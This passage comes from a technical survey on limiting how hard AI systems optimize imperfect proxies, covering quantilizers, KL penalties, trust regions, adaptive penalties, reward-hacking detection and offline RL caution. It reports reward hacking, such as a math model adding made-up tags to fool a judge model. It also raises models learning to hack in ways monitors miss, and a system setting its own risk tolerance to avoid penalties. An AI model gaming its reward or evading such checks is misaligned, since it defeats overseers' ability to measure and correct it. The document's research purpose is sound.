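An agent with correct beliefs would not need the limit. If it knew that 1% of plans had unreliable scores, without knowing which, it would calculate that expected value peaks at 1.9 for plans scoring about 4.3 and falls at higher scores. It would look for a plan scoring about 4.3 however many it drew. The agent with the wrong beliefs does best with a limit of around 64 plans, which gives it an expected value of 1.3. The limit prevents much of the loss that the mistake would cause in a wider search. The designers can impose it without knowing what the mistake is, though they would need some evidence to choose how many plans to allow.

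An agent that allows for unreliable plans can still choose badly if it misjudges how common they are. If it thought one plan in a million was unreliable, when one in a hundred was, it would prefer a plan with a score of about 7.2. It would expect a value of 3.4 and get about 0.08.

Designers could add a second level of beliefs about how wrong the first might be. This helps if they left something they know out of the first level. But the system would still be maximizing based on an approximation, so the same problem would remain however many levels they added. Gillen's proposal avoids this regress by using a bound on how wrong the beliefs could be to limit how hard the system optimizes.

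The charity example shows how hard it is to get even the first level right. titotal chose the spread of true effects and the spread of errors, so both were known. A real evaluator sees only estimates that mix the two, and errors may be correlated between similar charities. titotal concludes that correcting for the curse introduces new sources of error and could make things worse.

### Goals the system leaves out

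A system's beliefs can also omit something that people care about, and no amount of evidence about the remaining goals will add it. Armstrong lists conditions under which people need not worry too much about a system that maximizes a probability-weighted mix of possible goals. The system must put the goals on comparable scales, and it must allow for diminishing returns, so that it does not trade away all friendship for twice as much fun. The system must also include the true goal among those it considers and not give it an unfairly low probability because it is complicated. Armstrong thinks this last condition is the hardest to ensure.

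Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines what happens when it fails. In Neth's model, which builds on work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, several valuable features of the world compete for limited resources, and the proxy counts only some of them. Maximizing the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level, because as long as any of that feature remains, the system can give up a little of it and use the resources to raise the score.

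In one of Neth's examples, the true value is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Resources allow any combination where 2^happiness + 2^beauty is at most 20. Maximizing happiness produces 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the total value from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 units of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world started with 2 of each. So maximizing a proxy is sometimes better than doing nothing. Neth shows that it is worse if the world already has some of a feature the proxy doesn't count, and losing all of that feature would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. These conditions seem to hold in most situations where people have something to lose.

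The theorem shows where maximization ends up, but not when the damage starts. Neth suggests "chill optimization", which means pursuing the proxy until the true value starts to fall, then stopping and building a better proxy. This adjustment rule requires much less than a correct set of beliefs, because people only need to know whether things are getting better or worse. Neth warns that even this is hard to know, since the effects may come late or have other causes.

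### What heavy tails change

How much a system loses by searching too hard depends on how often its proxy makes extreme errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. It considers a system that picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does.

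If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected actions grows without bound as the threshold rises. Such a system needs no limit, even without good beliefs. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value eventually falls back to that of the base policy, because an extreme total usually comes from one extreme part, which in this case is nearly always the error. The quantilizer then does best at some intermediate q, and lowering q further reduces the average true value.

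A penalty on KL divergence also fails when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose that under the base policy the chance of a score above t is 1/t². A policy could raise the chance of scores above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. This would add at least 10 to the average score, but the policy's KL divergence from the base policy would be only 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 rules out the policy in the example because it caps any increase in probability at a factor of 100.

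The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, programs that score a language model's output during training, seemed to have light tails. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model closely followed a bell curve. A direct search for texts with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best text it found 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of divergence from the original model and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These reward models were small by today's standards, and Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors are not independent of true value. They also warn that future reward sources could have heavy tails.

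A sample of 16,000 texts provides little evidence about outcomes rarer than one in 16,000, and a quantilizer starts to select for such outcomes at about 14 bits of optimization. Beyond that point, a Bayesian system's beliefs about the tail depend mainly on the shape its designers assumed for the distribution, so strong optimization relies heavily on beliefs that have barely been tested against data.

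### Which mistaken beliefs evidence can correct

A separate limit protects against mistakes in the system's beliefs, including ones nobody has thought of. It can do this because confidence in the base policy comes from that policy's own record and does not depend on those beliefs.

Evidence from use can reduce the same risk if it compares what the system expected with what happened. When the coding agent draws 64 plans, it chooses an unreliable one about a fifth of the time, so ten audits have a 91% chance of including at least one unreliable plan. On average, the agent expects such a plan to be worth about 5, and the auditors find that it is worth about 0. By the agent's own beliefs, an error that large is seven standard deviations, so one is enough to show that the beliefs are wrong. If the agent drew 16 plans instead, the auditors would need about 36 audits for a 90% chance of including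 an unreliable plan.

More readings from the same scoring program would not help. If the program scores a bad plan too highly every time, the readings are consistent, so the calculated error variance shrinks and the agent grows more confident in the plan. Its caution fades by itself, as the Bayesian promised, but only because the same error keeps repeating. Audits also miss harm to anything the auditors do not measure, such as beauty in Neth's example.

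Audits also reveal only the mistakes that affect choices at the current strength. Suppose one plan in a million is unreliable. At n = 64, the system would pick such a plan in about one choice in 42,000, and a few hundred audits would almost certainly miss it. At n = 1,000,000, it would pick one in more than one choice in five. Clean audits at 64 are therefore very weak evidence about the failure rate at a million, but they support a move to 128, which can at most double the failure rate.

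## Adaptive penalties and trust regions in reinforcement learning

Most automatic methods for adjusting optimization strength come from reinforcement learning, in which a training program improves a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. After each update during training, the program measures how the policy has changed and adjusts the penalty weight or the trust region for the next update. These adjustments usually end when training does, and the deployed system keeps the strength the last setting produced.

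Each of these rules compares a measurement with a target and changes a setting by a fixed formula. An operator could use the same formula during deployment to adjust the number of draws in best-of-n sampling, but the measurements are harder to reuse. A training program can discard a bad policy before anyone uses it, so it can rely on signals that show only whether learning is stable. A deployed agent's mistakes affect users, so a rule that sets how hard the agent optimizes needs a signal that changes when the true value falls.

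### Comparing predicted and actual improvement

The classical trust-region rule comes from numerical optimization, where a program looks for the highest point of a function that is costly to compute. At each step, the program builds a simple approximation of the function around its current position and trusts it only within a radius R. It moves to the point inside that radius where the approximation is highest, then computes

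ratio = actual improvement / predicted improvement

In a common version of the rule, the program doubles R if the ratio is above 3/4 and the step reached the edge of the region. It halves R if the ratio is below 1/4, and also undoes the step if it made things worse. Otherwise R stays the same. The program therefore takes larger steps where its predictions have been accurate.

If the function is a proxy, the ratio measures only how well the program predicts the proxy. Suppose a single number, x, describes a policy whose proxy score is 10x − x² and whose true value is 4x − x². The proxy peaks at x = 5 and the true value at x = 2. The program approximates the proxy with a quadratic curve, which is exact here, so the ratio is always 1.

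| Step | R | x after the step | Ratio | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 21 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 25 | −5 |

The program doubles the region twice and ends at the worst point it has visited.

The same rule works well if the actual improvement comes from auditors' measurements of the true value. The first step raises the true value by 3, while the approximation predicted 9. The ratio is 1/3, so R stays at 1. The second step, to x = 2, raises it by 1, while the approximation predicted 7, so R falls to 0.5. Every later step lowers the true value, so the program undoes each one and stays at the best point.

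This version would suit deployment, but it needs many audits because the third step lowers the true value by only 0.25. If individual results have a standard deviation of 1, auditors would need about 200 results from each policy for an 80% chance of detecting that drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

### Trust regions for policies

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) applied the idea to policies, in a method known as TRPO. It rests on a lower bound:

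reward of the new policy ≥ L − C × KLmax

L is an estimate of the new policy's total reward, based on data from the current policy, and KLmax is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation. If the policy does not change, the right-hand side equals the current reward. An update that raises the right-hand side therefore cannot lower the reward.

The guarantee is too strict to use directly. Its constant is C = 4γε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to rewards at each step and ε is the largest amount by which any action is better or worse than the policy's average. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. A change of 0.01 nats subtracts 396 from the guarantee, while the estimated gain can be at most 100.

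TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a constraint, which allows larger updates. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2020) writes the update out. The program maximizes

average of [π(a) / π_old(a)] × A(a), subject to average KL(π_old ‖ π) < δ

where π_old is the latest policy and A(a), the advantage, is how much better action a is than that policy's average. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that the worst possible loss of reward from such an update depends on δ. The designer chooses δ in advance, so TRPO does not widen or narrow its region by comparing predicted with actual improvement as the classical rule does. The signal it tracks is the KL divergence from the latest policy, and its response is to restrict the update.

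Developers also use this bound when they train language models on tasks with checkable answers. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds with the KL divergence taken in either direction. It also replaces the worst case over prompts with an average over a batch, because the worst case is impractical to compute. A limit on the average still allows large changes on rare prompts. If the average divergence of the new policy from the old one must stay below 0.01 nats, the divergence on one prompt in a thousand can still reach nearly 10 nats. A change of that size can make an answer almost certain when its previous probability was about one in 22,000.

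### Penalties that track a target

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the widely used method PPO, includes a version with an adjustable penalty. The designer sets a target for the KL divergence between one policy and the next. After each update, the program measures the actual divergence, d, and changes the penalty weight:

- if d < target / 1.5, halve β
- if d > target × 1.5, double β

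The divergence rarely missed the target by a wide margin, and when it did, the penalty coefficient β quickly adjusted. The penalty still performed worse than PPO's other version, clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update.

*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses this rule, with a target of 0.02 and β kept between 0.01 and 5. Nine doublings take β from the bottom of that range to the top. Once β reaches 5, the penalty cannot become any stronger, even if the policy is still changing too fast.

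*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) introduced a smoother rule, often called the Ziegler controller after its first author. It measures the KL divergence from the original model instead of the latest policy, and calculates

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β_new = β × (1 + K × e)

where K sets the speed of adjustment. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally uses K = 0.2, so each update changes β by at most 4%. Doubling β takes 18 updates, compared with one under PPO's rule.

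The controller's purpose was to make experiments comparable. Training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the original model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The controller brought them to the same distance. It also lets the designer state the limit in nats instead of choosing β, whose effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards double, the controller doubles β and the policy stays the same.

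A limit in nats still leaves open how the system uses them. In the earlier example where only cheats score, a controller with a target of 2.76 nats would settle at a policy that cheats half the time, and its reading would be the same if those nats had gone into better work. (The reading also says nothing about whether the base policy behaves well in unfamiliar situations.)

### Adjusting for randomness

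Soft actor-critic is an algorithm often used to control robots. It adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, equal to a weight called the temperature times the policy's entropy, H, which is the average of −log π(a). *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) sets the temperature automatically, by treating it as the price of a constraint that keeps entropy at or above a target. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the objective that the program minimizes. With the temperature written as T, a small step towards the minimum is

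T_new = T − step size × (H − target entropy)

If the policy is less random than the target, T rises and the bonus for randomness grows. If the policy is more random than the target, T falls and the policy can concentrate on the actions with the highest estimated value.

The entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty on divergence from a uniformly random policy. With N possible actions, a policy with entropy H has a KL divergence of log N − H from the uniform policy, so raising entropy lowers the divergence by the same amount. Soft actor-critic therefore uses random behaviour as its base policy. This helps a system explore during training but offers little safety in deployment, because a robot's nearly random movements can still be dangerous.

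*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses the method to train an underwater robot that follows pipelines. The algorithm adjusts the temperature, T, to bring the policy's entropy towards a target of −1.8 (entropy can be negative when actions are continuous), but T cannot fall below 0.018. The algorithm aims for a policy in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(estimated value / T). At the minimum temperature, an action whose estimated value is 0.1 higher than another's is about 260 times as likely. Without the minimum, T could approach zero, and the policy could come to always choose the action with the highest estimated value.

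None of the signals in these methods measures true value. The KL divergence, the entropy and the ratio of actual to predicted reward depend only on the policy and the proxy. Two training runs with the same proxy, data and random numbers would therefore produce identical readings and settings at every step, even if the high-scoring outputs were good in one run and worthless in the other.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between an output's true value and its proxy score the proxy gap, and treats reward hacking as exploiting this gap. A rule can respond to the gap only if the rule's signal carries some information about it.

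### Choosing the anchor

The effect of a limit also depends on its anchor, the policy from which the program measures change. TRPO and the adjustable-penalty version of PPO use the latest policy as the anchor, so the limit applies to each update separately and small changes can add up.

Suppose a policy draws a number from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and each update shifts the curve's mean. If two such curves have means a distance m apart, their KL divergence is m²/2. An update of 0.01 nats therefore moves the mean by 0.141. After 100 updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 14.1 and the policy is 100 nats from where it started, even though the individual updates add up to only 1 nat. In general, n updates of s nats each can reach n² × s nats.

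If the updates went in random directions, the expected distance after 100 of them would be 1 nat. But a consistent error in the proxy pushes every update in the same direction. To guarantee that the policy stays within 1 nat of its starting point after 100 updates, the designer would have to limit each update to 0.0001 nats.

Anchoring to the original model prevents this accumulation but restricts learning. As the policy improves, it moves further from the original model, and the penalty can eventually outweigh the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it.

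A compromise is to anchor the penalty to the original model at first, then periodically reset the anchor to the current policy. In theory, this is the same as using a weaker penalty. The best policy after one stage is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). The second stage multiplies that by exp(r(y)/β) again, and after k stages the policy is proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(k × r(y)/β)

This is the solution for a single stage with a penalty weight of β/k. In the example where only cheating scores, one stage at β = 1 raises the rate of cheating from 0.1% to 0.3%, but five stages raise it to 13% and ten to 96%. As the number of resets grows, the system approaches a pure maximizer for any β.

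### Why resets did better than the theory predicts

Ackermann and colleagues compared a run that used β = 0.3 and reset its anchor every 200 steps with a run that used β = 0.06 and no resets. Five stages of the first run should be equivalent to one stage of the second. After 1,200 steps, the two runs had roughly similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a significantly higher true reward.

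The task was to summarize Reddit posts. A larger reward model, used as a substitute for true value, labelled the training data and scored the results. The table gives the percentage of cases in which this reward model rated each model's summary above a reference summary.

| Model | Ordinary KL penalty | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
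| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In tests on the smallest Pythia model, a weaker constant penalty did not match these results. Another schedule kept the original model as the anchor throughout and lowered the penalty to β/2 in the second stage, β/3 in the third and so on. This schedule has the same theoretical solution as resets at each stage, but in the tests it did better than a constant penalty and worse than resets.

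Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. They argue that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks in the proxy, where a small change in the answer produces a large change in the score. During each stage, the gradient (how steeply the average reward changes as the model's parameters change) first rose sharply, then shrank once the reward had levelled off. The reward model's errors on the policy's outputs shrank along with the gradient, so the next stage started from a region where the proxy was more accurate.

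The benefit did not extend to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets won 27.1% of comparisons and the ordinary penalty won 27.6%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, resets won 49.2% and the ordinary penalty won 52.8%. Penalizing large gradients directly did better than either, winning 29.2% with the smaller model and 59.2% with the larger one.

The size of the gradient is also a more informative signal than KL divergence. In one experiment, a small language model learned to answer mathematics problems while another model judged the answers. Without a penalty, it began to add excessive brackets and made-up tags that fooled the judge. The gradient grew as this hacking began and true accuracy collapsed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with a gradient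 penalty. Ackermann and colleagues had not tuned the strength of either penalty for this task. They warn that a proxy could also be wrong across broad, flat regions, where the size of the gradient would be misleading.

### Setting the penalty for each output

A single β treats every output alike, although the proxy may be reliable for most of them. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the penalty only where the proxy looks untrustworthy. They train image generators, and they measure uncertainty by comparing the proxy with two other reward models that play no direct part in the reward:

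uncertainty = share of the batch that an image beats on the proxy − average share that it beats on the other two

An image that beats 95% of its batch on the proxy but only 30% and 20% on the other models has an uncertainty of 0.70. GARDO applies the penalty to only about the most uncertain 10% of images in each batch. It resets its anchor when the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps if it does not. It also increases the reward for good images that differ from the others.

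He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two proxies. One checks whether an image contains the requested text, and the other whether it shows the requested objects in the right number and arrangement. The table also gives scores from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that GARDO did not use in training.

| Training method | Text score | HPSv3 | Object score | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
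| None (original model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| Penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO reached nearly the same proxy scores as training without a penalty and lost much less quality. On the object task, however, its images scored below the original model's, and the uniform penalty produced better images than GARDO did. The reward for variety also accounts for part of GARDO's result. Without that reward, its HPSv3 scores were 9.22 and 8.61.

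GARDO's signal carries some information about the proxy gap, because when reward models disagree, at least one is wrong. But an image that exploits a flaw shared by all three models would have near-zero uncertainty and receive no penalty.

Another option is to lower the reward itself. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) imagines an adversary that picks the true reward from the system's range of beliefs and pays a cost for choosing unlikely values. If the beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance v, the resulting reward is

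μ − v / (2β)

With β = 0.5, an output with a mean reward of 1 scores 0.75 if its variance is 0.25 and 0 if its variance is 1. The β in this formula penalizes the adversary, but for simplicity the method uses the same number as the KL penalty weight. Lowering β therefore both makes the system optimize harder and increases the deduction for uncertainty. As with the Bayesian discount, an output that the system is wrongly certain about has nothing deducted.

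### Holding high-scoring outputs more tightly

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, base the penalty on the proxy score instead of uncertainty. With the score scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weight for each image is

β for this image = proxy score × β

A poor image with a score of 0.1 gets a tenth of the full penalty, so training can change it freely. An image with a score of 0.95 gets almost all of it, because a further rise in the score is more likely to come from a loophole. This adjustment sped up learning with little loss of image quality.

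The penalty depends only on the proxy score, so a good image and one that exploits the proxy receive the same penalty if their scores match. The rule therefore relies on a general expectation about where hacking occurs, not on evidence of whether it is occurring.

Centered Reward Distillation uses two anchors. The first follows the policy slowly and keeps training efficient. The second is the original model, which prevents long-term drift. The original model is a weak standard on its own, so it runs with guidance, a technique that makes its images follow the prompt more closely. When Zhu and colleagues let the first anchor follow the policy quickly, the text score rose faster, but the divergence from the original model became large and unstable, and the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds.

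In the main experiments, also on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method raised the object score from 0.63 to 0.93 and the text score from 0.59 to 0.92. Scores on HPSv2.1, an older version of the human preference model, rose slightly from 0.279, to 0.284 in the object experiment and 0.281 in the text experiment. A competing method, DiffusionNFT, reached a higher text score of 0.97, but its HPSv2.1 score fell to 0.196.

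### Putting a ceiling on detected reward hacking

A more direct approach is to measure the hacking and raise the penalty when there is too much of it. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that have already finished training. It reconstructs what training rewarded by training a new reward model to tell the finished model's answers from the original model's. It then splits this reward into thousands of components, each responding to a recognizable feature of the text, such as restating the question or adding unnecessary caveats.

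Beigi and colleagues next take between 100 and 500 answers that people have labelled as hacked. They flag any component that adds to the reward on these answers and is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. The flagged components make up the hacking part of the reward, and the rest is the clean part. The program retrains the model to maximize the clean part while keeping the average of the hacking part below a ceiling, typically 10–20% of its original level. A multiplier, M, sets the strength of the penalty:

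M_new = the larger of 0 and M + step size × (average hacking reward − ceiling)

M grows while hacking exceeds the ceiling and shrinks when hacking falls below it. Of the adjustment rules covered so far, this one uses the signal most closely tied to known failures.

In one test, Beigi and colleagues measured how far the proxy reward exceeded the score from a trusted reward model, which stood in for true value. The difference was 1.86 with ordinary training, 1.42 with a KL penalty, and 0.45 with the ceiling on hacking. In a separate test of excessive caution, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.8%. A fixed penalty on the hacking part did about as well, with a difference of 0.41 and refusals of 8.2%. The adjustable multiplier therefore did not improve the outcome, although it spared the designers from finding the right penalty by trial and error.

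The signal covers only the kinds of hacking people have labelled. If the model discovers a new kind, the measured hacking can stay below the ceiling and M will fall towards zero while the true value drops. Detection was imperfect even for known kinds. When Beigi and colleagues compared a hacked answer with a normal one, the hacked answer got the higher hacking score in 86–91% of cases, depending on the type. Training against the score may also teach the model to hack in ways the score misses, the same problem METR raised about monitors.

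The rule would be more useful in deployment if the operator replaced the hacking score with the rate of confirmed failures in audits and used M to weaken optimization whenever that rate exceeded the risk tolerance. The operator would have to keep control of the tolerance, since a system that chose its own could set it high enough never to trigger a penalty.

### Can a cautious start make things worse?

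These methods assume that a stronger penalty is safer, even if it slows learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which greater caution in one stage of training led to more reward hacking in the next. If the result holds, developers could not assume that a cautious system will remain safe under further training.

Sahoo and colleagues first trained three copies of the language model Qwen3-14B on a fixed set of human preferences, using penalty weights of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.379. They then trained each copy on a proxy, the average score of three smaller reward models, and tracked the copy's true accuracy on mathematics problems. They measured damage as the total amount by which the proxy's relative growth exceeded that of accuracy. The damage was 31.1 for the least cautious copy, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most cautious.

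They propose that strong caution narrows the range of answers a model gives, which leaves it with fewer ways to improve and pushes the second stage towards flaws in the reward models. Their measurements give this explanation little support. After the first stage, the three copies' answers were almost equally varied, with entropies of 0.81–0.82. The paper states that a higher penalty weight lowers entropy, but the proof in its appendix derives the opposite. Disagreement among the reward models did increase with caution, from 1.80 to 2.09.

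The main result is also weak evidence. It comes from only three penalty weights, with no error bars, and three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The second stage also had its own KL penalty, which was larger when the first stage's penalty weight was larger, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a cautious start.

The least cautious copy's low damage total may also reflect the formula more than the model's behaviour. The formula divides the proxy and the accuracy by their starting values and counts only the periods when the proxy's figure is higher. For this copy, the difference fell as low as −3 million, which is about what the formula gives if the first accuracy reading was zero. Any correct answer after that would produce an enormous negative difference, which counts as no damage.

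Sahoo and colleagues suggest that future work could lower the penalty as uncertainty grows, the opposite of what GARDO does. A better first step would be to repeat the experiment several times at each starting weight, using the same second-stage penalty for every copy.

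## Systems that change their caution while in use

The adjustment rules used in training usually stop applying when training ends. A deployed system can still become bolder or more cautious without retraining if its designers have prepared for it. An agent trained on stored data can learn to act at many levels of caution and switch between them in use. A language model that picks from several candidate answers can choose from more candidates for one request and fewer for the next.

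An agent that learns only from stored data cannot test actions during training, so it has little evidence about actions that rarely appear in the data. This makes it especially prone to the optimizer's curse. The usual remedy is conservatism, which means giving uncertain actions low value estimates. Designers normally fix the degree of conservatism before training, and a poor choice can make the method fail.

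### A value for every level of caution

Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to estimate values at every level of caution at once. For each action, the agent learns the highest number that the true value will reach or exceed with probability 1 − δ. A small δ demands more confidence and so gives a lower estimate. For a single decision, the estimate is roughly

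average value in the data − w × √(ln(1/δ) / m)

where m is the number of times the action appears in the data and w is a constant.

Suppose w is 0.3. A familiar action appears 400 times with an average value of 0.6, and a rare one appears 4 times with an average of 0.8. At δ = 0.01, the agent estimates their values at 0.57 and 0.48, so it takes the familiar action. At δ = 0.5, the estimates are 0.59 and 0.68, so it takes the rare one. The choice switches at δ = 0.11. A rule that changes δ during use can therefore make the same trained agent more cautious or bolder.

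The full method applies the deduction at every step of a plan. Hong and colleagues prove that it gives true lower bounds in problems small enough to list every situation, but they leave open whether the bounds hold when a neural network estimates the values. In large problems they could not count individual actions reliably, so the method instead lowers the value of actions missing from the data, and does so more in situations that the data rarely cover.

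### Choosing the level from prediction errors

The agent picks δ by checking its own predictions. After each step, it compares the value it had estimated for its action with the reward it received plus the estimated value of the situation it reached (discounted for delay). The two should match, and the agent favours the levels of δ at which they match best.

The formula in the paper appears to do the reverse. It makes the probability of each level proportional to that level's total squared error. If two levels have totals of 1 and 3, the worse one gets a probability of 75%. Hong and colleagues adapted their rule from Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, who put a minus sign in front of the squared error and treat the result as the logarithm of a probability. That gives

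probability of a level ∝ exp(−total squared error)

and the better level gets 88%. Hong and colleagues almost certainly intended this version, because they describe their quantity as a substitute for a log-likelihood.

Even the corrected rule measures consistency, which is not quite the same as accuracy. When rewards are rare, the error mostly reflects the difference between one estimate and the next, so halving every estimate cuts the squared error to a quarter. Low estimates can therefore look more accurate than they are until the agent reaches a reward, and the agent may stay cautious for longer than the evidence justifies.

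### When conditions improve, and when they get worse

Hong and colleagues first tested the method on a grid of 64 squares with a goal, walls and lava. An agent that enters the lava earns nothing for the rest of the attempt. In the stored data, the agent slipped in an unintended direction on 30% of moves, but during the test it slipped on only 15%, which made a short, risky route worth taking. Over ten attempts, the adaptive agent lowered its caution and found that route. Conservative Q-learning, a standard method with a fixed level of caution, kept to a longer route that was more common in the data when its penalty was strong.

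Conditions in this test only improved. The reverse change matters more for safety, because an agent that starts out too bold may find out only by entering the lava. If the slip rate rises from 15% to 30%, and the short route includes four squares where one slip in three leads into lava, the chance of ending a trip in lava rises from 19% to 34%. An agent that learned only from its failures would need about 43 trips for an 80% chance of detecting the change (with a 5% chance of a false alarm), and about 15 of those trips would end in lava. An agent that counted slips would need about 42 moves, which it could make on a safe route. A rule for raising caution should therefore rely on signals, such as slips, that appear before any damage occurs.

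The larger test used 17 Atari games and three sets of play recorded while an agent was learning them. The table's scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and DQN, an early game-playing system, gets 100. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Stored play | Conservative Q-learning | Confidence-conditioned, fixed level | Confidence-conditioned, level chosen in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 56.9 | 56.2 (52.0–61.4) | 59.1 (51.8–65.6) |
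| Random 5% | 105.7 | 105.9 (102.3–109.9) | 110.1 (101.2–117.4) |
| First 10% | 65.8 | 64.7 (62.7–67.9) | 77.8 (69.1–87.2) |

On the two random samples, the intervals for the fixed and adaptive versions overlap heavily, so the evidence that adaptation helped is weak. The gain is clear only for the first 10% of play, when the recorded agent still played badly. Even there, a non-adaptive method that averages many value estimates without a conservative penalty scored 73.8. Much of the gain may come from being less cautious with poor data rather than from adjusting during play. The fixed level was also the one with the smallest prediction error in training, so a constant chosen for its game scores might have done better.

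### Trying something else after a mistake

Ghosh and colleagues make a more general case for adaptation. They prove that when stored data leave several possibilities open, even the best fixed policy, however conservative, can do far worse than one that responds to what has happened so far. In one of their examples, an agent must leave a room with four doors, and a photograph shows which one is unlocked. If the agent misreads the photograph, a fixed policy will keep it pushing the same locked door.

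Suppose the agent gives the four doors probabilities of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of being the unlocked one. A fixed policy that always tries the most likely door gets out of 60% of rooms. An agent that rules out each door it finds locked gets out of 80% by its second attempt and all of them by its fourth.

Their method, APE-V, trains several value functions on the same data, each representing a different guess about how the world works. The policy receives the current weight on each guess as an input. The weights start equal, and after every step the agent reduces the weight of the functions that predicted poorly. Training covers many different weightings and accounts for how the next observation will change them, so the policy can learn to value an action for the information it would provide. In the locked-room test, the agent saved time by trying nearby doors first instead of trying doors strictly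 in order of likelihood. It often got out even when only one of the value functions had read the photograph correctly. A conservative agent built from a similar ensemble did badly in such cases, because one mistaken function was enough to give the right door a low value.

The gains elsewhere were smaller. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for both a conservative ensemble and a single value function. After training on 200 mazes, it solved 31%, compared with 23% and 24% respectively. On simulated walking robots, it scored slightly higher than the conservative version on most of the medium-quality datasets but lower on one (98.5 against 101.8). Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the robot data rarely leave distinct possibilities for the agent to choose between.

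An agent that tries a locked door loses only a little time. When a mistake is permanent, trying something else afterward doesn't help, so the agent has to avoid the mistake in the first place. APE-V accounts for a possible disaster only if at least one of its value functions predicts it, and because all the functions learn from the same data, they may all miss the same disaster.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that designers should train agents to stay flexible if they will keep learning during use. Strongly conservative training can push the probability of a useful action so close to zero that the agent never tries it again, even if later experience would have shown its value. Relaxing caution during use has little effect if training has already removed the alternatives.

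Ni and colleagues also present the opposing view, that conservatism should come first because value estimates for unfamiliar actions are often too high and because it suits settings where mistakes have serious consequences. They reply that adaptation does not rule out moderate conservatism, and that a system can adjust its level of conservatism during use. They concede that overestimation returns once designers relax the explicit penalties.

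Existing tests cannot settle the disagreement because few measure whether an agent improves with use. Ni and colleagues propose scoring agents over several episodes in a range of environments, some that resemble the stored data and some that differ from it. A total score could still hide serious harm in the first few episodes. To assess safety, such a test should report early failures separately and include environments that have become more dangerous.

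### Caution that varies from place to place

Some methods vary the level of caution between situations instead of over time. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, starts from implicit Q-learning, a method that values a situation by averaging the results in the data with extra weight on the better ones. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much extra weight the better results get, so a higher setting is more optimistic. The original method uses one setting everywhere. UNIQ trains several value estimates and calculates

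uncertainty = disagreement between the estimates / typical size of large prediction errors on held-out data

The division, a form of conformal calibration, puts different tasks on a common scale. An uncertainty of 1 puts the setting halfway between its limits, and greater disagreement among the estimates makes the method more pessimistic.

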